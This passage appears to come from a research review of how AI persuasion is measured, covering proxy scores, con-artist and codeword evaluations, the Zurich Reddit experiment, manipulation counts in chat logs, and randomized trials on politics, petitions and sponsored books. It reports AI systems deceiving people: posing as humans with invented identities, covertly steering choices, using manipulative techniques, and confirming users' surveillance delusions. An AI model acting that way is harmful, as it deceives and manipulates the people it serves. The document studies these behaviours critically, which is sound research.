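Another of their experiments tested whether the wording of an ad changes who receives it. They removed all targeting, so Meta could show the ads to anyone in the UK, and ran 30 identical copies of each ad. Men made up 62.7% of the audience when the ad had only a picture, and 54.4% when it had text in a tone meant for women. Emphasizing parts of the article suited to young people raised the share of 18-to-24-year-olds from 41% to 49%. But a tone meant for people over 55 reduced their share from 14% to 8%. Tailoring an ad can therefore change its audience without the advertiser asking for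 it, and sometimes reduces the share of people it was meant for.

### What researchers call personalization

Some of the disagreement over tailoring comes from using one word for different methods. Tappin and colleagues' model used evidence about which ads had worked on which people, whereas GPT-4 was given only a list of traits. This may be why targeting showed a clearer benefit in Tappin and colleagues' study, although that study also covered different issues and used video rather than text. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) recorded personalization only as "yes" or "no", which would put both methods in the same category.

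Some studies of personalized messages also don't test whether personalization helps. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between two ads tailored to a personality trait, one by a model and one by human experts. The model's ads won 51.1% of the time, a statistical tie. This suggests that the model can tailor an ad about as well as an expert can, but because both ads were tailored, it doesn't show whether tailoring made either more effective.

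The choice of outcome measured can matter as much as the method. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes recent experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations. Researchers who measured only trust could therefore report a success even if donations had not changed.

Newer chatbots can also personalize their replies by remembering earlier conversations. In a five-day trial that Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues ran at Google DeepMind, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that remembered their previous conversations, one that had a profile of them from a survey, or one that had no information about them. Changes in how close people felt to the chatbot, and how useful they found it, depended more on repeated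 use than on personalization. A study that tested only the chatbot with memory might have credited the memory with changes that would have happened anyway, much as the Yahoo! ads seemed to cause searches that people were already making.

Personalization affected how much people told the chatbot about themselves and how receptive they were to its advice, and these effects differed between memory and survey profiles. But the chatbots were giving advice, not arguing for a position. In political experiments where models did argue for one, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that personalization had only a small effect compared with how developers trained and prompted the models.

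## AI persuasion scores that lack a comparison group

Measuring a change of opinion properly takes a control group and often thousands of participants, so researchers and AI companies frequently use proxy measures instead. These are quantities that are easier to measure than the effect itself, as attributed sales were for advertisers. The table lists five common proxies and the counterfactual each one lacks.

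| Proxy | What goes in | What comes out | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of persuasiveness | A text and readers' opinions of it | An average score or a win rate | What the readers would have believed without the text |
| ChangeMyView percentile | Replies to old Reddit posts, and outsiders' scores for them | How often a model's reply outscores a person's | What the author of the post would have believed without the reply |
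| Model judges and simulated listeners | Text or conversations between models | A score or a success rate | How a real person would have responded, with and without the message |
| Counts of manipulative techniques | Transcripts | The share of replies that contain a technique | What the person would have done if the model had not used it |
| Rates of harmful influence in chat logs | Ordinary conversations | The share that a classifier flags | What the same users would have believed and done without the chatbot |

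### How persuasive a text seems

The simplest proxy for persuasion is to ask readers how persuasive they find a text. A reader may give it a high score because she already agreed with it or expects it to sway other people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* warns that such ratings may overestimate persuasion, partly because readers are judging a hypothetical case. The paper uses measures of belief or behaviour wherever a study had one, but two of its 12 estimates rest on ratings alone.

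Raters can also favour a fluent style over a sound argument. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, ran 192 debates on British politics among 13 students and nine AI systems they had built from three models. They then asked crowdworkers to compare pairs of excerpts and choose the more persuasive speaker. Across 9,702 judgements, all nine AI systems ranked above every student. The debaters were also ranked by who won under formal rules of argument, for instance because the other speaker conceded their claim. The AI systems ranked much lower on this measure, and the students were competitive with them.

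The formal ranking doesn't measure persuasion either, because the speakers were arguing for assigned sides, and conceding a debate is different from changing one's mind. The crowdworkers also agreed with each other only weakly (0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The overall ranking was still stable, so the ratings measure something about the texts, but not whether anyone's opinion of the health service changed.

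### OpenAI's ChangeMyView percentile

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with about four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing enough to reconsider awards it a "delta". OpenAI's *o3 mini system card*, a safety report on one of its older models, explains how the company turned the forum into a test:

1. Collect old posts, along with persuasive replies that people wrote to them.
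2. Have the model write its own replies to the same posts.
3. Show human raters a post and a reply, and ask them to score the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5.
4. Using 3,000 of these scores, calculate how often a randomly chosen model reply outscores a randomly chosen human one.

OpenAI reports the result as a percentile, and GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored between the 80th and the 90th. But the people who wrote the posts never saw the models' replies. The raters were outsiders who may never have held the opinion in question, so the scores don't establish that these models change more minds than 80% of people do.

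A percentile also doesn't show how large a difference is. If every human reply scored 3 and every model reply scored 4, the model would be at the 100th percentile whether the extra point meant many additional changed minds or none.

### The University of Zurich's test

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested models on the live forum, where the posters themselves decided whether a reply had changed their view. The posters didn't know AI accounts were answering them.

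The team's extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure. Software selected new posts that a model could answer without knowing about recent events, and the researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply. For generic replies, the models received only the post. For personalized replies, they also received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's Reddit history. The third kind came from a model the researchers had trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, a model picked one through a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after a delay of at least ten minutes.

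| Replies | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalized | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Ordinary human replies | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The abstract's main claim is that the AI replies were three to six times as persuasive as the human ones. But the study randomly assigned posts only to different kinds of AI reply, not to an AI or a human commenter, so the comparison with people is observational.

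The two sets of replies differed in several ways besides who wrote them. The AI accounts answered only posts that passed the filter, and posted one carefully selected reply on each. The human figure covers everyone who answered a post directly, including people who quickly wrote a single sentence. The AI replies also tended to come early, when a poster may be more attentive. The researchers report that the AI advantage remained after they adjusted for timing and didn't depend on topic. These checks help, but the Facebook studies showed how much bias can remain after adjusting for far more factors.

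The randomized comparison among the AI replies is more informative. Personalization made no clear difference, as in several of the experiments on tailored messages. Training on successful comments seems to have made replies less persuasive, but those replies all came from a version of GPT-4o, while the other two kinds came from a mix of three models.

Missing posts weaken even this comparison. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped those that later disappeared, leaving 478. People may delete a post because of how the discussion went. If the AI had earned no deltas on the deleted posts, its success rates across all the posts would be less than half of those in the table. The human figure could have a similar problem.

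The test also had no group of posts without an AI reply, so it can't show how many posters would have changed their minds anyway. People who post on this forum are often half-ready to reconsider. If a poster gives a delta to an AI reply that arrived after 15 minutes, a person might otherwise have made the same point an hour later and earned the delta instead. Deltas therefore have the same weakness as last-click attribution. The test could have measured the AI's incremental effect by randomly leaving some posts without an AI reply and comparing the share of posters in each group who awarded a delta to anyone.

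Nobody is likely to repeat the test in this form. The researchers told the forum's moderators about it in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the members on April 26. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) report in *How Far Did They Go?* that Reddit then banned the accounts, its chief legal officer called the researchers' actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the lead researcher received a formal warning.

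Researchers can compare AI and human persuaders fairly by randomly assigning people to talk to one or the other. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) did this with conversations about UK policies. The AI shifted opinions 8.2 points further on a 100-point scale than ordinary crowdworkers, and 5.6 points further than the winners of a persuasion tournament. So the Zurich team may have been right that AI persuades better than most people, even though their comparison couldn't show it.

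### Model judges and simulated listeners

Many tests don't use people. In MakeMePay, which OpenAI also ran on o3-mini, one model plays a con artist and another, GPT-4o, plays someone who has just been given $100. Before OpenAI added safety measures, o3-mini got a payment in 79% of conversations but only 9% of the money on offer, so its apparent skill at manipulation depends on which figure is used. Both figures include any payments GPT-4o would have made if an honest model had simply asked.

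In MakeMeSay, a model has to get GPT-4o to say a codeword without GPT-4o realizing what the word is. The codewords include "exhausted", which could easily come up in a conversation even if nobody was trying to elicit it.

Researchers could easily fix this problem with simulated listeners, which, unlike people, can start the same conversation twice. The difference between a listener's responses with and without the message would be a real incremental effect. But the effect would be on a model, so measuring it is useful only if models respond to persuasion roughly as people do.

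*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested whether models are persuaded by the same arguments as people, using 3,016 pairs of replies to ChangeMyView posts. In each pair, only one reply had earned a delta, the forum's marker for a changed view. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately on whether it would change their view. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models gave less weight to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility than people did. They also preferred replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post, whereas people were more often persuaded by something new.

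The models agreed with each other much more than with the human posters. A researcher who checks one model judge against another could therefore mistake shared errors for accuracy.

The labels in this study may also miss some good replies. A good reply may have received no delta because another reply had already changed the poster's mind. That would make the models look somewhat worse than they are.

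Simulated people may still be good enough for rough averages. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four models and rank them, then had GPT-4o play each person in the same experiment. The simulation recovered the overall ranking of the four models but predicted individual preferences poorly. The simulated people also raised different topics from the real ones and resembled each other far more. The study measured which model people liked, so simulations of changed beliefs could be more or less accurate.

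Another approach is to train a judge on human reactions. The judge in *SAD* (2026) learned to predict how many likes an argument would get, and its scores correlated at 0.71 with votes on ChangeMyView. That is a good result for predicting popularity, but most people who vote on a reply didn't write the post, and many probably agreed with the reply before they read it.

### Nine tests and fifteen models

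If these automated tests all measured the same ability, they should rank models in a similar order. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, adapted nine published tests and ran them on the same 15 models. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another.

Among the eight tests that gave consistent results when repeated, the average correlation between rankings was 0.25, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Most of that agreement came from the small models, which ranked near the bottom on nearly every test. Among the five most capable models, the average correlation was zero.

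This is partly because a score mixes a model's ability to persuade with its willingness to try. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, and the researchers counted refusals as zero. Another test requires models to convince a listener of something false. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but in 64% of its answers it corrected the false claim instead of defending it. When it did defend the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. Its low score on this test reflected its reluctance to defend false claims, and it would be very persuasive if a user got around that reluctance.

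The scores also partly reflect general ability. On one test of honest persuasion, the models' ranking matched their scores on ordinary knowledge and instruction-following tests more closely than it matched any other persuasion test. The five tests of honest persuasion agreed fairly well with each other, at 0.56, but the three tests of manipulation didn't agree with each other or with any other test. With so few tests, that pattern is only suggestive. This much disagreement means that the tests can't all be measuring the same thing, though agreement wouldn't have proved that they measure persuasion.

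### Counting attempts

Some researchers measure attempts at persuasion rather than success. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) uses a model judge to score how far a message is an attempt to persuade, "regardless of whether persuasion has actually occurred". Because the score measures the propensity to attempt persuasion, it requires no estimate of what the listener would have believed without the message, so long as nobody treats it as a measure of efficacy.

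Jaidka and Ahmed counted techniques in the 1,532 comments that the Zurich accounts posted. In 43% of them, a model claimed an identity, such as a profession or a history of trauma. In 65%, it appealed to personal experience, which it didn't have. These counts are good evidence that the accounts deceived people, but not that the deception worked, because Jaidka and Ahmed didn't compare the comments that earned deltas with those that didn't. Even that comparison would have been observational, and the models may have told personal stories mostly on topics where posters were easier to persuade.

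### Google DeepMind's study of 10,101 people

The DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues measured both propensity and efficacy, on questions of public policy, investment and health supplements in the UK, the US and India. It randomly assigned each participant to a control group, which read one-sided cards, or to one of two groups that talked to Gemini 3 Pro. In one of the Gemini groups, the model had a hidden goal of steering people toward one option but was told not to deceive them or make things up. In the other, it was told to pursue such a goal using specific manipulative techniques.

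Participants gave their opinion on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers counted a belief as stronger if the person moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale they already leaned toward. They counted a switch if the person crossed the midpoint to the side the model or cards favoured.

Participants then had chances to act. In the policy experiments they could sign a petition, or give part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group. In the investment experiments they could ask to see a financial adviser, or stake extra money on the strategy they had chosen. In the health experiments they could ask to see a health adviser, or give up part of their bonus for a trial of a supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were made up, but participants learned this only afterward.

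The percentages below come from the study's counts. The percentages for stronger beliefs cover people who started neutral or on the favoured side, and the percentages for switching cover people who started on the other side.

| Outcome | Cards | Model with a goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: stronger belief | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
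| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investment: stronger belief | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Investment: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investment: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Investment: staked money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: stronger belief | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
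| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Talking to the model changed beliefs more than the cards did on policy, and much more on investment. It also led more people to sign petitions and stake money, though the small rise in donations could be due to chance. On health, the model given only a goal strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. Participants found the model repetitive and unhelpful there, perhaps because of its safety training. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, possibly because they looked like reviews from other users. A weaker set of cards would have made the same model look more effective.

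To measure propensity, the researchers had a model judge look for eight techniques, including false urgency, false promises and making people doubt their own perceptions. At least one appeared in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal, and in 30.3% from the model told to manipulate. Yet on nine of the 12 outcomes, the two versions' effects were too similar to tell apart.

The researchers counted manipulative techniques only in the policy conversations, where the two versions didn't differ clearly on any of the four outcomes. More than tripling the rate of manipulation therefore had no detectable effect, though a small one is possible because the data are consistent with an increase of up to about five percentage points in petition signing. The three clear differences were in investment and health, where nobody counted techniques, so it isn't known whether manipulation caused them.

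The counts of manipulative replies are uncertain. The model judge agreed with two human readers on 95% of clear examples but only 57% of borderline ones. Human readers had trouble too, and experts agreed slightly more with the model judge than with laypeople. When simulated participants replaced the real ones, the share of replies with a manipulative technique rose to 22.3% for the model given only a goal and 64.5% for the model instructed to manipulate. Simulated participants can therefore distort measurements of how often a model uses manipulative techniques, as well as whether those techniques work.

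Participants in India differed from those in the UK and the US on nearly every outcome. For example, they were more likely to commit money in the policy and health experiments. But this comparison pooled all three experimental groups, including people who had only read cards, so it doesn't show whether the model persuaded Indian participants more. Comparing the model's effect with that of the cards within each country would show this.

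### Why appeals to fear and guilt may look weak

The DeepMind researchers also checked which techniques correlated with belief change. People were less likely to change their beliefs in the direction the model was arguing for if their conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to if the model had disparaged some group or made them doubt the sources around them.

Chance decided which version of the model each person talked to, but not when the model appealed to fear. The model may have done so mostly when someone was resisting. Suppose 1,000 people talk to a model, half of them open to its view and half resistant, and that appealing to fear always helps. The model tries fear on 100 of the open people and 400 of the resistant ones.

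| | Model appealed to fear | Model did not |
|---|---|---|
| Open people who changed their minds | 65 of 100 (65%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| Resistant people who changed their minds | 100 of 400 (25%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Everyone | 165 of 500 (33%) | 260 of 500 (52%) |

Fear raises the chance of a changed mind by five points in both groups, but in the bottom row it seems to lower that chance by 19 points. An analyst who saw only that row would conclude that fear backfires. The positive correlations could mislead in the opposite direction if the model disparaged other groups mostly when a person seemed ready to agree.

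Appeals to fear may really have put people off. To find out, researchers could randomly instruct the model to use or avoid them and keep everything else the same. The actual experiment changed instructions about many techniques at once, and only the model given just a goal was told not to deceive. It therefore measured the effect of one set of instructions against another, which may differ from the effect of any one technique.

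### Harmful influence in chat logs

AI companies also have records of how people use chatbots in ordinary life, without payment or an experimenter. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. The paper defines disempowerment as a person coming to hold inaccurate beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values.

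A smaller Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one rated the rest for disempowerment potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. "Potential" means that a conversation could have this effect on someone, whether or not it did. More than 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test, since a model that always answered "mild" would pass it on every conversation except those the human rated severe.

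The most common severe problem was potential distortion of a person's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude told people who believed they were under surveillance that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". Potential problems of any kind that were moderate or severe appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software.

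The researchers separately looked for signs that the harm had occurred, which they call actualized disempowerment. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some people had acted on a conspiracy theory. Others regretted sending a message that Claude wrote, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Counting actualized cases doesn't measure a chatbot's incremental effect, which depends on what people would have believed without it. Suppose 1,000 people tell a chatbot that their neighbours are spying on them, the chatbot agrees, and 700 of them still believe it a month later. If 700 would have believed it anyway, the chatbot had no effect. If only 500 would have, it kept 200 people in a false belief. If 800 would have, perhaps because they would otherwise have gone to a forum full of people with the same fear, the chatbot helped. The logs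 would look the same in all three scenarios. Expressions of regret are better evidence because they reflect the person's own estimate of what they would have done otherwise, though that estimate can be wrong.

Self-selection can make chatbots look more influential than they are. Users decide what to talk about, and Sharma and colleagues found that people most often sought out distorted beliefs and built on them, and Claude went along. Many presumably already held those beliefs, just as many people who see a retargeted ad have already decided to buy. Conversations in which users seemed emotionally attached to Claude also had higher rates of disempowerment. Attachment may make people easier to mislead, or people who enjoy hearing that they are right may become attached.

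Self-selection can also hide influence. Someone who follows bad advice and never returns leaves no sign of harm in the log, so the researchers regard their rates of actualized harm as probable minimums. A slanted answer about tax policy could shift a neutral reader's opinion without the reader or the chatbot writing anything a classifier would flag. Comparing users with non-users wouldn't solve the problem, because if well-informed people use chatbots more, users may hold more accurate beliefs than non-users even if the chatbot is making those beliefs worse.

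Trends over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, when Anthropic released new models. The researchers say they can't attribute the rise to any particular model from these data. Different people may have started giving ratings, or users may have begun to trust Claude with more personal problems. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so the ratings weren't a warning sign.

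An experiment run during people's ordinary chatbot use can supply the missing comparison group. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) randomly assigned people to either a normal chatbot or one that covertly argued against their view on one policy.

### What the proxies are good for

Some questions about AI influence don't depend on a counterfactual. If a chatbot tells a frightened person that a conspiracy against them is real, the developer has a reason to fix it even if the person would have kept believing it anyway. Akbulut and colleagues argue similarly that manipulation wrongs people whether or not it succeeds, because it undermines their ability to reason. A developer can learn whether a new model manipulates more than the old one by giving both the same prompts and counting the manipulative responses from each.

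Automated tests can also cover behavior that would be unethical to test on people, such as fraud. Their results are most useful when researchers report refusals separately from success, so that readers can tell whether a model refused to deceive or was unable to. Researchers who have trial results can also check how well a proxy predicts real effects.

Chat logs can also help researchers decide which trials to run. The DeepMind experiments covered policy, investment and health, but not relationships, the subject with the highest rate of disempowerment potential in the Claude logs.

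## What randomized trials of persuasive chatbots measure

Researchers can avoid selection bias, the advertisers' main error, by randomly assigning participants either to talk to a persuasive chatbot or to join a control group. They can then estimate how much, on average, the conversation changed participants' beliefs or behavior compared with the control group's activity.

The participants in these trials are paid volunteers, and almost everyone assigned to a conversation has it. The estimated effect is therefore barely diluted, unlike in ad experiments, where many people never see the ad. The trials estimate how a conversation affects someone who has agreed to have it, but they don't measure how many people would start one without being paid.

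### How far a conversation moves opinions

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest trials, three experiments covering 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model that argued for one side, and then rated the statement again. The effect is the difference in average final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two turns and still collect their fee, but they averaged seven turns over nine minutes.

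A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 10.5 points. A 200-word message by the same model moved them by 6.9 points, about two-thirds as much. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had trained them differently after pretraining. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. The training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

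*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports the researchers' estimate that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive settings would have an effect of 16 points on average and 26 points among people who initially disagreed. The models all date from May 2025 or earlier, so newer ones could be more persuasive.

Opinions about presidential candidates moved less. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Their preferences moved by about two to three points on a 100-point scale. The effects were several times larger in similar trials with 1,530 people in Canada and 2,118 in Poland. The researchers suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump that a few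 more facts made little difference, in replies to referees published with an earlier version of the article, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025).

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two trials of somewhat newer models, with 19,145 people. The models argued about a $15 federal minimum wage or about lower college fees for illegal immigrants. In the November 2025 trial, the model always argued against the participant's existing view, and the outcome was whether the participant switched sides. On the minimum wage, where the estimates were most precise, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share who switched by 16.7 percentage points compared with a control group. GPT-5 raised it by 14.5 points, Gemini 3 by 13.6 and Grok 4 by 10.7.

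These figures can't be compared directly with the 10.5 points for GPT-4.5. Someone who moves from 45 to 55 on a 100-point scale counts as having switched, but someone who moves from 5 to 45 doesn't, despite moving four times as far.

The newer trials also cast doubt on whether telling a chatbot to use facts and evidence generally makes it more persuasive. Chen and colleagues copied the instruction that had worked best in the *Science* experiments. It seemed to make Claude a little more persuasive, but GPT-5's effect was 11 points with the instruction and 20 without it.

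### Compared with human persuaders

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots with a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. On college fees, the video raised support by 13.5 points and the chatbots by 20.3. The team planned the same comparison for the minimum wage, but a technical fault showed people a blank page instead of the video. They instead used an estimate from an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the samples, so only the comparison on college fees is randomized. Even in that comparison, people spent much more time with the chatbots, which typically wrote about 600 words over seven turns, and a longer video might also have raised support more.

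*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined experiments that compared models with human persuaders. On average, models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). Models and people therefore changed minds by about the same amount, which does not imply that either failed to persuade.

That average comes from seven studies, with 12 estimates and 17,422 participants. Five of the estimates came from tests of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven came from tests of a single message instead of a conversation. About three-quarters of the variation among the estimates reflected real differences between studies, so the average may not describe any particular setting well. When the researchers tried to explain the variation by model, subject and format together, GPT-3 models came out more persuasive than GPT-4 models. That result may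 be due to having too few estimates for such an analysis, and the researchers warn of overfitting. Their search ended in May 2025, too early to include the trial in which AI beat the winners of a persuasion tournament.

### Steering people toward sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested persuasion in online shopping. In the study, run at Princeton, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495, either by using an ordinary search page or by talking to one of five AI models.

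Each time the system returned a list of books, it randomly chose one in five to be "sponsored". The sponsored books were therefore no better than the rest on average, and people choosing at random would have picked one about 20% of the time. The detection score in the table is the share of sponsored books among those a person named as promoted. People who noticed no promotion scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
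|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference, but telling the chatbot to persuade added 34 points. The warning and labels reduced the effect only slightly, if at all. Salvi and colleagues tested the last two versions a few weeks after the others, so comparisons with the first three aren't strictly randomized.

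The experiment measured which book people chose, not whether they would buy one, since everyone had to pick a book and it was free. When the researchers offered a dollar in exchange for the book, between 30% and 39% of people kept the book, with no clear difference among the five versions. So the chatbot had a large incremental effect for the sponsors by diverting choices from other books, but there is no sign that it made people want books more, and a shop that sells all the books might gain nothing from it.

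### From opinions to actions

People who agree with a cause don't always act on it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured action directly in two trials with 14,779 UK adults, who gave 17,950 responses. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. About four-fifths of participants talked to a model that tried to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The rest talked to a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

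Everyone then had a chance to sign the petition. To count as a signer, a person had to go to its page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organization behind it, and click the button.

In the September 2025 trial, the persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. In March 2026, with newer models and different instructions, the increase was 19.7 points. Donations also rose, but by small amounts. In the first trial, people gave the organization about eight pence more from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. In the second, they were 6.1 points more likely to direct 25 pence to it. The first trial also let people raise money by clicking on a screen up to 100 times. Those who talked to the persuasive model clicked 2.3 more times on average, but this effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers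 left out the child poverty petition.

The chatbot changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, but it increased signing mostly among those who did. Supporters had little room to agree more strongly, but many had presumably never gotten around to signing. Counting signatures alone would have credited the chatbot for supporters who were going to sign anyway, just as attribution credits ads for customers who were going to buy anyway.

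### Whether changing minds more means more signatures

The researchers then checked whether the kinds of conversation that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. Across the first trial's 15 conditions (five models, each with three kinds of instruction), the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second trial, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differed detectably from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that results from trials that measure only opinions may generalize poorly to behaviour.

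The correlations are weak evidence for this, because the first trial had only 15 conditions and the second only eight. A standard approximation gives 95% confidence intervals of −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. If the true correlation were 0.5, a trial with 15 conditions would fail to detect it about half the time, and one with eight would fail about three times in four. Thousands of participants make the estimate of each condition's effect more precise, but they don't increase the number of conditions.

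The effects on signing also left little variation to explain. All eight strategies in the second trial increased signing, by 16.2 to 23.7 points, while their effects on support for the petition ranged much more widely, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. Some of the variation in signing was noise, which pulls a correlation toward zero. A test for differences among the strategies gave a value of 22.4, when chance alone would give about 7, so chance probably accounts for around a third of the variation. In the first trial, each condition had about 430 people, few enough for chance to shift its signing effect by roughly two points.

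The data can still rule out a very strong relationship between changes in opinion and signing. Across the same 15 conditions, how much people said they had learned correlated at 0.87 with the effect on support for the petition, but at −0.15 with the effect on signing it. If changes in opinion had predicted signing as well as self-reported learning predicted changes in opinion, the data would probably have shown it.

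Comparing the instructions gives better evidence for their conclusion. In the first trial, telling the model to give facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random mix of other instructions. The effects on signing were about 12 and 13 points, respectively. In the second trial, the factual strategy was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at producing signatures, at 16 points compared with an average of 20 for the others. The strategy that produced the most signatures, at 23.7 points, let the model choose among all the techniques, including helping people plan when and how they would act.

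These comparisons are based on thousands of randomly assigned people. They are good evidence that one kind of conversation can change opinions more than another without getting more people to sign, at least for factual arguments. But they compare kinds of conversation, not individuals, so they don't show whether a person who changes their mind becomes more likely to sign.

### What the control group did

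The effect a randomized trial measures depends on what its control group does. The American election trial had no neutral group. Lin and colleagues compared people who talked to the pro-Harris model with people who talked to the pro-Trump one, so the difference combines the effects of both. After the conversations, and adjusting for earlier answers, the share who said they would vote for Harris was 3.1 points higher in the pro-Harris group than in the pro-Trump group. Within the pro-Harris group, that share rose by 2.1 points from before the conversations to after. In Canada, the corresponding figures for Mark Carney were 8.4 and 5.0.

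The smaller figure is closer to what a campaign would want to know if it used a chatbot and its rival didn't. But that figure is a before-and-after change, with no control group to show how answers would have shifted after an unrelated chat. Another trial, on a Massachusetts proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs, included a control chatbot, but only for people who began strongly for or against the proposal. For people with less strong views, it again compared two chatbots arguing opposite sides.

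The petition trials included a neutral chat, but it never mentioned the petition. The 19.7-point effect therefore includes any increase in signing that would have followed any seven-minute discussion of the cause, or a plain request to sign. A control chatbot that described the petition evenly would help separate the effect of persuasion from that of a reminder. In the DeepMind study, where the control group read one-sided cards, the models raised petition signing by five or six points. The two studies differed in many other ways, but more persuasive control material should shrink the measured effect.

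### People who leave before the end

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but they can stop being comparable if different kinds of people drop out of each. Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 people to a persuasive chatbot and 1,000 to a neutral one. In each group, 400 people would sign a petition whichever chatbot they used, and the other 600 would not. The persuasive chatbot annoys 100 of those 600, who dislike the cause, and they quit. If nobody quits the neutral group and the trial counts only people who finish, the signing rate is 44% (400 of 900) with the persuasive chatbot and 40% (400 of 1,000) with the neutral one, a difference caused entirely by dropout.

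| | Persuasive chatbot | Neutral chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Finished | 900 | 1,000 |
| Signed | 400 | 400 |
| Share of finishers who signed | 44.4% | 40% |

Comparing only the people who finished shows an effect of 4.4 points, even though the chatbot persuaded nobody. Researchers often check whether the groups lost people at the same rate, but equal rates don't rule out this error. If 100 people also left the neutral chatbot out of boredom, and 40 of them would have signed, then 360 of the remaining 900 would sign, which is still 40%. Both groups would have lost 10%, and the comparison would still show a false effect of 4.4 points.

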